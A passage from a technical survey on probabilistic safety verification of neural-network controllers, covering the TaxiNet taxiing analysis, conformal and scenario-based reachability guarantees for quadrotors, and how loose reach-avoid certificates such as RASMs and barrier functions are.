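Widening the interval by 0.05 on each side raises the bound to $0.25^5$, or 0.00098, about three times as much.

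The assumption that misses are independent matters far more. Five images of the same obstacle, taken within a fraction of a second, are nearly identical. If fog or an unusual shape makes the network miss the obstacle in the first image, it will probably miss it in the others. In the extreme case, where the network misses it in either all five images or none, the failure probability is 0.2, more than 600 times the bound of 0.00032. A model that depends only on the distance to the obstacle can't represent this correlation, however wide its bins are. It would need an extra state variable for whatever makes the obstacle hard to see.

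*ScenicProver* (2025) is a framework for obtaining probabilistic guarantees for separate components of such a system and combining them into a guarantee for the whole.

### Replacing the vision network with a table

For aircraft taxiing, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does the same kind of replacement with a real network and reports every probability. Boeing is developing an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading relative to it. A simple controller then steers left, right or straight ahead.

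The analysis divides the distance into five classes (centre, two on the left and two on the right) and the heading into three (straight, left and right). Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on 11,108 test images with known positions and counted how often it confused one class with another, which gives a table called a confusion matrix. The table shows the confusion matrix for the heading, with counts as percentages of the row total.

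| True heading | Images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages, and a similar table for the distance, replace the camera and the network. The rest of the model is deterministic. At each step, the model draws a reported position and heading at random, the controller responds, and the aircraft moves to a new class. The result is an ordinary Markov chain, and PRISM calculates the failure probabilities in less than a tenth of a second.

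The aircraft fails if it is more than 8 metres from the centreline, which puts it off the taxiway, or if it turns more than 35 degrees away from the centreline, which makes it hard to steer back.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that rejects an image if it produces a pattern of neuron activity that had accompanied wrong estimates on a separate set of images. After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it stops after ten rejections in a row. The guard rejected 18% of the test images. On the rest, heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76% and distance accuracy from 62% to 66%.

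The paper plots its results, but their values can be calculated from the Markov chains it prints. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. The horizons of $N=4$ and $N=30$ allow 3 and 29 moves, because the counter starts at 1.

| Moves | Failure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 3 | Turns too far | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 29 | Leaves the taxiway | 21% | 14% |
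| 29 | Turns too far | 25% | 13% |

Without the guard, nearly half of all runs fail within 29 moves, although the controller would never fail if the estimates were always correct. Much of this is due to the asymmetry in the heading table. TaxiNet often misclassifies a straight heading as left, so the controller turns the aircraft right. TaxiNet then correctly classifies only about half of the right headings.

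Almost every exit within three moves follows the same path. The controller turns right when it should go straight, and then fails to turn back twice:

$$0.266 \times 0.199 \times 0.172 \approx 0.0091.$$

### How far the taxiing numbers can be trusted

These values are calculated exactly, but from measured error rates, so they are not certified probabilities in the sense used for RASMs. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculated confidence intervals with a tool called FACT, which takes the image counts as input. The intervals, plotted for confidence levels from 95% to 99%, are narrower for the guarded system.

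Sampling error is a minor problem with so many images. For the 0.9% probability of leaving the taxiway within three moves, a standard approximation from the printed counts gives a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 1.0%. FACT uses a more conservative method and is much slower. It couldn't go beyond $N=4$ within two hours, so the failure probabilities of 21% and 25% have no confidence intervals.

Păsăreanu and colleagues could reach even $N=4$ only by leaving out every confusion that never occurred in the test images. For example, TaxiNet never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. That confusion can make an aircraft that already points left turn further left, which is an immediate failure in the model. They could compare results with and without the unobserved confusions in only one case, and the difference was very small.

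The larger uncertainty is whether the images represent the conditions the aircraft will meet. The analysis assumes that they are independent samples from those conditions, and that the conditions don't change. If the confusion matrix comes from images taken on sunny mornings and TaxiNet performs differently in rain, the confidence interval doesn't account for the difference.

*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) computes the starting states from which a simulated aircraft with a TaxiNet controller leaves the runway, and compares them with those for perfect vision. The network causes additional failures mainly near the runway's edges, and the result depends strongly on where along the runway the aircraft starts. A single table for the whole taxiway averages over these differences. TaxiNet also did worse near the edges on the Boeing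 test images. It recognised 84% of the images taken on the centreline, but only 25% of those furthest to the left and 36% of those furthest to the right.

As with emergency braking, the model draws an independent error at every step, but a shadow or a worn line could mislead the network several times in a row. In the model, an aircraft that is centred and straight has a 27% chance of turning right by mistake, but it turns too far within two moves in only 1% of runs, because the same mistake rarely happens twice. If the mistake always repeated, that figure would rise to 27%. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases, so it can't show which is more realistic.

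The guard depends on the same assumption that each new image is an independent draw, which gives ten rejections in a row a probability of $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. On a real taxiway, the next image would show almost the same scene, and the guard would probably reject it for the same reason. The aircraft would stop far more often than the model predicts, which may be safe on an empty taxiway but would make the system much less useful.

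## Quadrotors and other models beyond five dimensions

The taxiing model has only two state variables, while a full model of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has 12, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proved lower bound on the reach-avoid or safety probability of a 12-state quadrotor with a neural controller and random disturbances. The published results are either proofs about smaller models or statistical guarantees for the full one.

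### Why grids stall

Most of the low-dimensional proofs rely on a verifier that checks every cell of a grid. With 100 cells per axis, each added dimension multiplies the number of cells to check by 100.

| State dimension | Cells | Time at a billion cells per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 10 microseconds |
| 4 | 100 million | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | $10^{12}$ | 17 minutes |
| 12 | $10^{24}$ | 32 million years |

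Memory runs out even sooner, because storing one four-byte number per cell takes 4 terabytes in six dimensions. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) put the practical limit of grid solvers at five to six dimensions.

Coarser cells don't help much. The five-dimensional certificate in *Training with Hard Constraints* needed 342,208 cells. Spreading the same number evenly over 12 dimensions would leave fewer than three cells per axis. Each cell would then span more than a third of the drone's range in each of tilt, speed and rotation rate, and hardly any useful condition holds across a region that large.

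Some methods skip the grid and follow only the region that the system can reach from its starting states. *Learning Approximate Forward Reachable Sets Using Separating Kernels* (2020) explains that these methods also struggle with a 12-state quadrotor and its neural controller, because the runs spread apart before they converge, which makes the region hard to enclose with intervals. The paper instead approximates the region from 50 simulated runs.

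### Proofs for six-state models

Leaving out rotation halves the number of state variables. *Reach-SDP* (2020) keeps only position and velocity and lets the controller set the tilt angles and thrust directly, as if the drone could tilt instantly. This makes the plant linear, and only the controller links the three directions of motion. The controller is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, trained on 4,531 examples to imitate model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short sequence of actions at every step.

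*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) adds uniform noise to the drone's motion and sensors. For each of 12 steps of 0.1 seconds, it computes a box that contains every state the drone can reach. Computing all 12 boxes took less than five seconds. This worst-case analysis shows that the drone avoids any unsafe region outside the box at each step, but it covers only 1.2 seconds of flight by a drone that doesn't rotate.

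The starting sets in such tests can be tiny. In *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022), the starting positions of a six-state quadrotor vary by 2 to 10 centimetres and the velocities by 0.0002 metres per second. A method that divides the starting set evenly to tighten the boxes still timed out after 27 hours.

### A guarantee from ranked errors

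Conformal prediction turns errors on simulated runs into a probability guarantee, and the number of runs it needs doesn't depend on the state dimension. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) applies it to a 12-state quadcopter that a neural controller keeps hovering at a set height. Gaussian noise acts on all 12 variables, so the system has the high dimension, neural controller and noise that the missing proof would have to cover.

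Each run lasts 5 seconds, in 100 steps. The starting positions and velocities are uniform between −0.2 and 0.2 in each direction, and the angles and rotation rates start at zero. The method has five steps:

1. Simulate 40,000 runs and train a network to predict a whole run, which is 1,200 numbers, from its starting state.
2. Compute a set that contains the network's predictions for every permitted start.
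3. Simulate 20,000 new runs for calibration. For each one, record the largest prediction error over all variables and steps, after scaling the errors to make them comparable.
4. Sort these errors and pick a high one as the threshold.
5. Enlarge the set from step 2 by the threshold.

The result is a "flowpipe", a tube through time that should contain nearly every future run. To pick the threshold for $L$ calibration runs and a permitted miss rate $\varepsilon$, conformal prediction uses the error with rank

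$$\ell = \lceil (L+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil,$$

counted from the smallest. For 20,000 runs and 99.99%, this is the 19,999th, or the second largest. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 20,001. It exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the two largest, which has a probability of 2/20,001, just under 0.01%.

A 99.99% guarantee needs at least 9,999 calibration runs, while 50 runs could support at most 50/51, or about 98%. The method keeps the number of runs this low by taking the largest error of each run. An earlier version treated the 1,200 predicted numbers separately and would have needed 24 million runs.

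A flowpipe implies a reach-avoid probability if it lies entirely inside the target at some step and doesn't touch the unsafe set before then. Hashemi and colleagues report the flowpipe without a target. For one fixed layout of obstacles, it would be simpler to count how many simulated runs fail, but an engineer can later compare the flowpipe with any layout.

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, tightened the flowpipes by training a small network for each time step and using principal component analysis to align the error box with the directions in which the errors vary most. The table gives both papers' results for systems with more than five dimensions that assume an accurate simulator, plus one that allows for a small mismatch. All the systems have Gaussian noise.

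| System | State dimension | Controller | Horizon | Guaranteed probability | Calibration runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, hovering | 12 | Neural | 5 s (100 steps) | 99.99% | 20,000 |
| Quadcopter, sequence of goals | 12 | Neural | 5 s (steps 500 to 5,000) | 99.99% | 20,000 |
| Powertrain, with mismatch | 27 | Not neural | 2 s (4,000 steps) | 95% | 10,000 |

### Lucky calibration runs and wrong simulators

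The 99.99% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the simulator might have produced. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes this "marginal" coverage from a guarantee that holds, with a stated confidence, for the reachable set an engineer actually computed.

With the second-largest error as the threshold, there is a 41% chance that the computed set's coverage is below 99.99%. One calibration run exceeds this threshold, so the rule for one failure among $n$ runs applies, and the coverage is at least 99.976% with 95% confidence. With a mismatch of zero, the formula for simulator mismatch gives the largest error as the threshold instead, which lowers the chance of coverage below 99.99% to 14%.

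An inaccurate simulator is a bigger problem. Hashemi and colleagues measure the mismatch between the simulator and the real system by the total variation distance $\tau$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The guarantee falls by about $\tau$. They made the noise variance in the "real" system 1.8 times as large as in the simulator, which gave an estimated $\tau$ of 0.14. Allowing for a $\tau$ of up to 0.15 reduced a 95% guarantee to 80%. A threshold chosen for 80% without this allowance covered only 71% of the errors.

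This method can give a 99.99% guarantee only if $\tau$ is below 0.0001. In the powertrain test, a noise variance 20% above the simulated one required an allowance of 0.04. The 300,000 runs that Hashemi and colleagues used to estimate $\tau$ are also too few to detect a difference as small as 0.0001.

The flowpipes are wider than the guarantee requires. All 10,000 test runs of the quadcopter stayed inside the flowpipe, even with the larger noise. One reason is that the flowpipe combines the predictions for all starting states and then adds the error margin to the whole set, though each run only has to stay near its own prediction. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set may also be far from the full set of reachable states, because it only has to contain a new random run with the stated probability.

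### Counting failures among random starts

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) starts from DeepReach, which trains a network to estimate each state's safety margin, meaning how close the system comes to failure from that state under the best possible control. The controller always takes the action that raises this estimated margin fastest. States with an estimated margin above a chosen level form the candidate safe set.

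To check the set, they draw $N$ random states from it, simulate one run from each and count the failures $k$. With confidence $1-\beta$, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the set is unsafe if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures when a share $\varepsilon$ of the states fail. With no failures it is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which gives the $3/n$ rule at 95% confidence. Lin and Bansal use $\beta = 10^{-16}$, which turns $3/n$ into about $37/n$, so that confidence level takes only about 12 times as many runs as 95% confidence for the same $\varepsilon$.

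This bound comes from scenario optimisation, which finds the best solution that satisfies a random sample of constraints and then bounds the probability that a new constraint violates it. Here the solution is a single number, the lowest threshold that bounds the sampled values after $k$ of them are discarded. Conformal prediction picks the same number by its rank, and Lin and Bansal prove that the two methods give identical bounds. At Lin and Bansal's confidence level, the 20,000 quadcopter runs would support a coverage of only about 99.8%.

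Here $\varepsilon$ limits how often the system itself fails, whereas in the ten-dimensional result of *Training with Hard Constraints* it limits how often a certificate's conditions fail.

Their main example is a nine-state model of three cars that must not collide. Each car has two position variables and a heading, and drives at constant speed. They sampled 3,684,118 starting states, enough to support a 99.999% guarantee if none failed. The largest set without failures had a volume of 0.56. Tolerating some failures lowered the guarantee to 99.974% and raised the volume to 0.81.

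Feng and colleagues improved the training by adding approximate solutions from MPC. Their quadrotor, which has to avoid a pillar for one second, has 13 state variables because they describe its orientation with four numbers instead of three. The table gives the guarantees from both groups, all with a confidence of $1-10^{-16}$. None of the systems has random disturbances. The number of test runs is the minimum the formula requires when no run fails.

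| System | State dimension | Horizon | Guaranteed share of safe starts | Minimum test runs | Size of verified set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | Fixed time | 99.99% | 368,000 | 19% |
| Three cars | 9 | Fixed time | 99.99% | 368,000 | 80% |
| Racing car | 7 | 1 s | 99.9% | 36,800 | 76% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 1 s | 99.9% | 36,800 | 94% |
| Publisher-subscriber system | 40 | 1 s | 99.9% | 36,800 | 97% |

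The rocket is the only reach-avoid task in the table. Lin and Bansal could not verify any part of its original safe set at 99.99%. They obtained the 19% after retraining the network on simulated outcomes.

State dimension is a poor measure of difficulty in these tests. Training took 5 hours for the seven-state car, which has to stay on a winding track, but 3 hours for the quadrotor and 2.8 hours for the 40-state system. The quadrotor collides with the pillar in only 3% of the state space, so most random starts are safe for one second anyway. *Approximate Stochastic Reachability for High Dimensional Systems* (2019) reaches a million dimensions by treating 170,000 independent six-state quadrotors as one system.

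Feng and colleagues also used the car's safety network to correct an unsafe controller. All 30 test runs of up to 25 seconds ended in a collision without the correction, and none did with it. Thirty collision-free runs show only that the success rate is at least about 90%, at 95% confidence, and the formal guarantee covers just the first second.

### A random start is not every start

The three cars face no random disturbances, so a 99.99% guarantee allows one start in 10,000 to always end in a collision. The worst start may therefore have a success probability of zero, whereas a RASM that certifies 99.99% would rule this out.

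With noise, the same average failure rate over starts can still result from very different risks. A rate of 0.01% could mean that every start fails once in 10,000 runs on average, or that a small group of starts always fails. But at most 1% of starts can have a failure probability above 1%, since otherwise the average would exceed 0.01%.

A small share of the verified set can cover a wide range of states, as with the sampled certificates in ten dimensions. For the 13-state quadrotor, 0.1% of the verified set has the same volume as a box that spans 58% of the range of every variable.

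The share also depends on how the experimenter draws the starting states. A real drone takes off from a pad or comes out of an earlier manoeuvre, so its starting states are not spread uniformly over all positions, orientations and speeds. If some failing states are 100 times as common in practice as in the sample, a failure rate bounded at 0.1% in the sample could reach 10% in practice.

### Proofs that avoid the grid

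The method in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2025) could be used to prove safety from every starting state. It bounds, with a stated probability, the distance between a noisy run and a noise-free run from the same state over the whole horizon. If the noise-free run stays at least that far from the unsafe set, the noisy run is safe with that probability.

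For a horizon of $T$ steps and a failure probability of $\delta$, the permitted distance at step $t$ is

$$r_t = L^t \sigma \sqrt{\frac{1-L^{-2T}}{1-L^{-2}}\,\Big(c_1 n + c_2 \ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

Here $n$ is the state dimension, $\sigma$ the size of the noise and $L$ the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ come from the proof, and one valid choice is $c_1 = 1.39$ and $c_2 = 4$. With these values and $\delta = 0.001$, going from 3 to 12 state variables increases the distance by only 18% if $L$ and $\sigma$ stay the same.

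The difficulty is that the distance grows much faster when $L$ exceeds 1. When $L$ is 1, the fraction under the root equals $T$, so the distance grows with the square root of the horizon. At $L = 1.05$, the distance after 100 steps is 43 times as large as at $L = 1$. A neural controller that reacts sharply in just one part of the state space can push $L$ above 1, and the formula uses that value throughout.

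The two published examples have fewer states than a full quadrotor, and neither has a neural controller. One is a six-state chain of masses and springs controlled by MPC, with a safety probability of 99.8%. With an older bound, the controller's planning problem had no solution for any probability above 96%. The other is a three-state wheeled vehicle that avoids obstacles for 5 seconds with a probability of 99.9%. That figure is not fully proven, because the vehicle's noise-free reachable set was computed by sampling.

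For the 12-state quadrotor, this approach would need a small enough $L$ for the drone and its network together, and a proved reachable set for the noise-free drone. *Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter* (Gu and Kumar, 2024) uses a Lyapunov function to prove that a quadcopter with a neural controller stays within a safe set of starting states and converges to an equilibrium, even when its physical parameters vary. This stability result gives no probability of failure under disturbances such as gusts.

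## Why the certified values differ and how loose they are

The proved values for neural controllers and neural plant models range from 33% to 100%. The table lists the main ones and leaves out statistical guarantees. "Safety" marks results that cover only avoiding the unsafe set. A dash means no simulated success rate is available for comparison.

| System | Method | State dimension | Randomness | Horizon | Certified | Simulated |
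|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum near upright | RASM | 2 | Bounded noise | No limit | 92.1% | – |
| Pendulum near upright | logRASM | 2 | Bounded noise | No limit | 99.9999% | – |
| Obstacle avoidance | RASM | 2 | Bounded noise | No limit | 90.4% | – |
| Obstacle avoidance | logRASM | 2 | Bounded noise | No limit | 99.9999% | – |
| Nine Rooms route | Chained RASMs | 2 | Bounded noise | No limit | 33% | – |
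| Triple integrator | logRASM | 3 | Bounded noise | No limit | 99.9999% | – |
| Planar robot | logRASM | 3 | Bounded noise | No limit | 99.99% | – |
| Drone without rotation | logRASM | 4 | Bounded noise | No limit | 99.99% (5 of 10 seeds) | – |
| Pendulum swing-up | Hard-SAT | 2 | Brownian noise | No limit | 95% | 100%, number of runs not given |
| XV-15 aircraft | Hard-SAT | 3 | Brownian noise | No limit | 95% | 100%, number of runs not given |
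| Tora cart | 2-inductive barrier | 4 | Bounded sensing error | No limit | 100% (safety) | No failures |
| Learned pendulum | Polynomial barrier | 2 | Gaussian noise | 10 steps | 99.9% (safety) | – |
| Learned Husky robot | Polynomial barrier | 4 | Gaussian noise | 1 step | 53.9% (safety) | – |
| Learned puck, zigzag course | Backward recursion | 4 | Noise and random weights | 50 steps | 71.0%, average over all states | 100% of 500 runs |
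| Cruise control | Interval Markov model | 4 | Random actions | 7 steps, length not given | 96.9% (safety) | – |
| Cruise control | Star sets | 4 varied at the start | Starting state only | 50 steps | 95.12% (safety) | – |

None of these rows gives a usable looseness ratio, because the number of Hard-SAT simulation runs is not reported and the puck's two percentages refer to different starting states. Most of the available ratios come from small systems without neural controllers.

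### Which factors go with high values

Every reach-avoid value of 99.99% or more comes from a logRASM on a task with bounded noise, at most four state variables and no time limit. These features nearly always occur together, so the table can't show how much each contributes. Only two of them can be compared separately from the others.

One reason the certified values differ is the proof method. On the pendulum and obstacle-avoidance tasks, the values rose from about 90% to 99.9999% while the equations, noise and layout stayed the same. The controllers changed too, but Badings and colleagues also ran their own baseline under the same conditions, and it certified no more than 80% on either task.

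The other reason the values differ is the layout. The easy and hard versions of the linear system have the same equations and noise, and differ only in their starting states and unsafe patches. The baseline certified 99.9% on the easy version but could not certify even 80% on the hard one. The full method certified 99.9999% on both, but the hard version took 175 seconds on average, compared with 42 for the easy one, and one of the ten hard runs timed out.

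The effect of bounded noise is harder to isolate. The logRASM proof assumes that disturbances come from a closed and bounded set, so there is no logRASM result for Gaussian noise. The 95% for Brownian noise is a threshold chosen in advance, so it doesn't rule out certifying higher values.

A higher state dimension makes the proof take more computation, which lowers the certified value when time runs out, but it has no direct effect on the true success probability. The triple integrator and the planar robot both have three state variables, yet only the triple integrator reached a certified value of 99.9999%. A single action solves its task, while the robot has to steer around an obstacle.

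All the rows for learned plant models have short horizons, and their proofs need bounds on a network's output. These rows' lower values could come from the horizon, the network bounds, the barrier or the controller.

### A walker with a known failure rate

An example with an exact answer shows where a proof's bound becomes loose. At each step, a walker on the whole numbers moves down by 1 with probability 0.7 or up by 1 with probability 0.3. It starts at 2, its target is 0 and its unsafe level is 10.

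Let $h(x)$ be the probability of reaching 10 before 0 from position $x$. It satisfies $h(x) = 0.7\,h(x-1) + 0.3\,h(x+1)$, with $h(0)=0$ and $h(10)=1$. The solution is

$$h(x) = \frac{(7/3)^x - 1}{(7/3)^{10} - 1}, \qquad h(2) \approx 0.00093.$$

The true failure probability is therefore about 0.093%. A RASM $V$ that equals 1 at the start proves a failure bound of $1/V(10)$. The table compares the best bound from each of several families of functions.

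| Certificate | Value at 10 | Certified failure bound | Looseness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: $x/2$ | 5 | 20% | 215 |
| Quadratic: $(x^2 + 0.5x)/5$ | 21 | 4.8% | 51 |
| Best cubic | 85 | 1.2% | 13 |
| Exponential: $(7/3)^{x-2}$ | 879 | 0.114% | 1.22 |
| Exponential minus a constant: $h(x)/h(2)$ | 1,076 | 0.093% | 1 |

Every function except the linear one has an expected change of exactly zero in at least one state, where a RASM needs a small expected decrease. Valid RASMs can get as close as desired to the bounds from these four functions without reaching them.

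The losses follow from a balance. If $q$ is the failure probability and $D$ the total expected decrease of $V$ along a run, then

$$V(x_0) = q\,\mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{failure}] + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{target}] + D.$$

The proof drops the last two terms, so their values become slack in the bound. The linear certificate falls by 0.2 per step on average, and a run lasts about five steps, so $D$ is 0.995, which leaves only 0.005 of the starting value of 1 to account for failures. The exponential certificate doesn't fall on average, but it is still 0.18 at the target. Subtracting a constant removes that remainder and makes the bound exact.

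The tightest certificate is thus the failure probability itself, scaled to 1 at the start. It rises from 0.3 at position 1 to 1,076 at position 10, which is difficult for a low-degree polynomial to fit. The logarithm of the exponential certificate is a straight line with a slope of 0.85, which a logRASM can represent easily. This helps explain the logRASM's advantage on tasks where the risk grows roughly exponentially towards the unsafe set.

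The certified probability can be looser for continuous systems because $V$ may jump well past the required level when a run fails, or may reach that level in a state that is still safe.

### What the verifier adds

Even a certificate $V$ with an ideal shape must fall faster than the theorem requires, because the verifier allows for errors in its bounds on the current and next values and adds a margin for the states between grid points.

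The walker needs no grid, but adding a margin to its check shows how this loosens the bound. If $V$ must fall by 5% per step on average, the steepest exponential that meets this condition is $2^{x-2}$, because $0.7/2 + 0.3 \times 2 = 0.95$. The failure bound then rises from 0.114% to $1/2^8$, or 0.39%. If the margin exceeds 8.4%, no exponential passes, and the search finds no certificate even though the walker succeeds 99.9% of the time.

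Badings and colleagues reduce the margin by treating changes in the state and in the action separately. A change of 1 in the pendulum's motor command moves the next state by up to 8.4, but a change of 1 in the current state moves it by at most 1.8. The simpler formula uses 8.4 for both. For a controller with a Lipschitz constant of 0.47, the factor in the margin drops from $8.4 \times 1.47 = 12.3$ to $1.8 + 8.4 \times 0.47 = 5.7$. In two dimensions, a uniform grid then needs less than a quarter as many points.

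The bound on the expectation is too high because it uses the highest value in each cell of disturbances. For example, suppose a logRASM $V$ rises by 46 per unit and the disturbance is at most 0.02 in either direction. With ten cells, $V$ changes by 0.18 across each one, so the logarithm of the average is about 0.09 too high. Using 100 cells reduces the error to about 0.009, but two independent disturbances then require 10,000 combinations of cells.

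Interval arithmetic adds to this error by treating related quantities as independent. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, it places $x - x$ between −1 and 1, although the true value is always 0. A network combines the same inputs many times, so these errors accumulate from layer to layer.

Methods that replace the system with a finite model have a similar problem. If the model specifies only that the walker steps up with a probability between 0.25 and 0.35, the method has to use 0.35 at every step, which raises the failure bound from 0.093% to 0.50%.

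Finer cells reduce most of this slack but require more computation, and they don't help with a badly shaped certificate. When the threshold is an input, as it is for logRASMs and Hard-SAT, slack in the check leads to longer run times and failed searches rather than directly lowering the reported value.

### The worst start and the average start

The walker also shows how averaging over starting states inflates the looseness ratio. Suppose it can start at any position from 1 to 5. The failure probability is 0.03% from position 1 and 1.43% from position 5, so a certificate for the whole set can't give a failure bound below 1.43%. A simulation that draws the five starts equally often would estimate 0.48%, so even an exact certificate's bound would be about three times the simulated value.

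An experimenter can avoid this by simulating from the initial state with the highest certificate value. That state may not be the true worst case, but the comparison is fairer than one that averages over the whole initial set.

### Five sets of conditions compared

A RASM is one kind of certificate. In December 2025, *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* compared five sets of certificate conditions for reach-avoid tasks with no time limit. The most important properties of such conditions are convexity and completeness. Conditions are convex if any average of two valid certificates is also valid, which lets a solver search systematically. They are complete if a certificate exists whenever the claim is true.

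| Conditions | Main restriction | Convex | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety barrier plus a function that falls until the target | Some runs must stay safe forever | Yes | No |
| RASM | The system must never leave the modelled region | No | No |
| Multiplicative RASM, which shrinks by a fixed factor | Same as for a RASM | No | No |
| Discounted function | Needs a suitable discount factor | Once the factor is fixed | Under assumptions |
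| Two linked functions | The second must be bounded | Yes | Under assumptions |

The set of RASMs is not convex because the decrease condition applies only to states where $V$ is below the unsafe level, and those states change with $V$. RASMs are also restricted to a region that the system never leaves, but this restriction can be removed by also requiring $V$ to be above the unsafe level everywhere outside the region.

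The safety barrier fails when runs become unsafe after completing the task. In one test system, the safe set is a disc of radius 1, but the dynamics pull one variable towards 2. Every run eventually leaves the disc, so no barrier can prove that runs stay inside it. The last two sets of conditions still certified a 65% chance of reaching the target before leaving the disc.

The experiments searched for polynomial certificates with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, and for neural certificates with a learner-verifier loop limited to ten rounds. On two polynomial systems, semidefinite programming certified probabilities of up to 65% and 90%, while the neural search found no certificates. But semidefinite programming requires polynomial dynamics, which most neural controllers don't produce.

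The third system is linear, with two state variables and bounded noise. It reaches its target safely within two steps under every possible disturbance, so the true probability is 100%. The table shows how long the neural search took to certify only 80%.

| Conditions | Two layers of 4 neurons | Two layers of 8 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Safety barrier plus falling function | Failed | Failed |
| RASM | Failed | 31 s |
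| Multiplicative RASM | Failed | 14 s |
| Discounted function | 22 s | 33 s |
| Two linked functions | 33 s (second function uses 8) | 65 s |

The successes with larger networks prove that certificates of both RASM types exist for this system. The failures with smaller networks may be due to the network's size or to the search, and one example isn't enough to rank the conditions.

### When a tight certificate must exist

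The discounted conditions have a natural solution. Let $\kappa$ be a number slightly below 1, and count a success after $\tau$ steps as $\kappa^\tau$ instead of 1. The expected score from a state, with failures counted as 0, is

$$v_\kappa(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\kappa^{\tau}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{success}\}\big].$$

This score never exceeds the true success probability and approaches it as $\kappa$ approaches 1. If the true probability strictly exceeds the threshold, then for some $\kappa$ below 1 the score also exceeds the threshold and is therefore a valid certificate.

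For the walker, the failure bound is 4.8% with $\kappa = 0.99$, 0.59% with 0.999, and 0.14% with 0.9999. A $\kappa$ below 1 adds roughly $1-\kappa$ times the expected number of steps to the bound. Certifying a reach-avoid probability of 99.9999% for a task that takes five steps on average would therefore require $1-\kappa$ to be below 0.0000002, even if the system never fails.

The first such existence result covered a single starting state. Extending it to sets of starting states is difficult because each state may need a different $\kappa$, and the December 2025 comparison still listed this as an open problem. In August 2026, Xue and Ong solved this problem for closed and bounded sets in *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, assuming that transitions are continuous and that the true probability from every starting state exceeds the threshold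 by some fixed margin.

Xue's proof for continuous time shows how one discount can work for a whole set of starting points. Because the score is continuous, a discount that works for one starting point also works for nearby ones. A finite number of such neighbourhoods covers the set, so the mildest of their discounts works for all of them. The conditions then hold with a margin, so a polynomial can replace the exact score.

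Neural networks can approximate continuous functions in a similar way, so the September 2026 result on continuous certificates in *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* is relevant to them.

Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues (2026) go beyond reach-avoid to requirements on infinite runs, such as visiting a region infinitely often. Their certificates can come within any chosen error of the true probability, but only for systems with countably many states, which excludes a pendulum with continuous angles.

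### Finding and checking it

An existence theorem doesn't bound the size of the certificate. In Xue's two-dimensional example, the true reach-avoid probability is 98.46%. With a mild enough discount, proving a lower bound of 90% took a polynomial of degree 8, 95% took degree 10, and 98% took degree 14.

The search can also fail because of a setting that has nothing to do with the degree. Xue's population model has a true probability of 40.95%. In continuous time the discount is $e^{-\alpha\tau}$, and solving the model's equation with this discount gives the highest value that any certificate can prove for each $\alpha$:

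| Discount rate $\alpha$ | Highest provable value | Highest threshold Xue certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35.3% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 40.3% | 40% |
| 0.001 | 40.9% | 40.8% |

No degree is high enough to certify 40.8% with $\alpha = 0.01$, and every attempt up to degree 14 failed. An engineer who tried only $\alpha = 0.01$ might conclude that the 40.8% claim was false.

Solvers may also miss certificates that exist. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a threshold of 30%, Xue's search succeeded at degree 8, failed at degree 10 and succeeded again at degree 12. The search space for degree 10 includes every polynomial of degree 8, so the failure must have come from the computation.

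A neural certificate can also fail verification when the trained network meets every condition, because the verifier's bounds are too loose. Badings and colleagues could certify the planar robot only after they tightened the Lipschitz bounds. Their earlier candidates may have been invalid, or valid but impossible to confirm with the looser bounds, and a timeout isn't enough to tell which.

### Measuring looseness at 99.9999%

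By the $3/n$ rule, three million failure-free runs show only that the true failure rate is probably no higher than the certified bound of one in a million. Showing that this bound is at least 10 times too high would take 30 million failure-free runs, and showing that it is at least 1,000 times too high would take three billion. Measuring a true rate of one in 10 million with a standard error of 10% of that rate would take about a billion runs.

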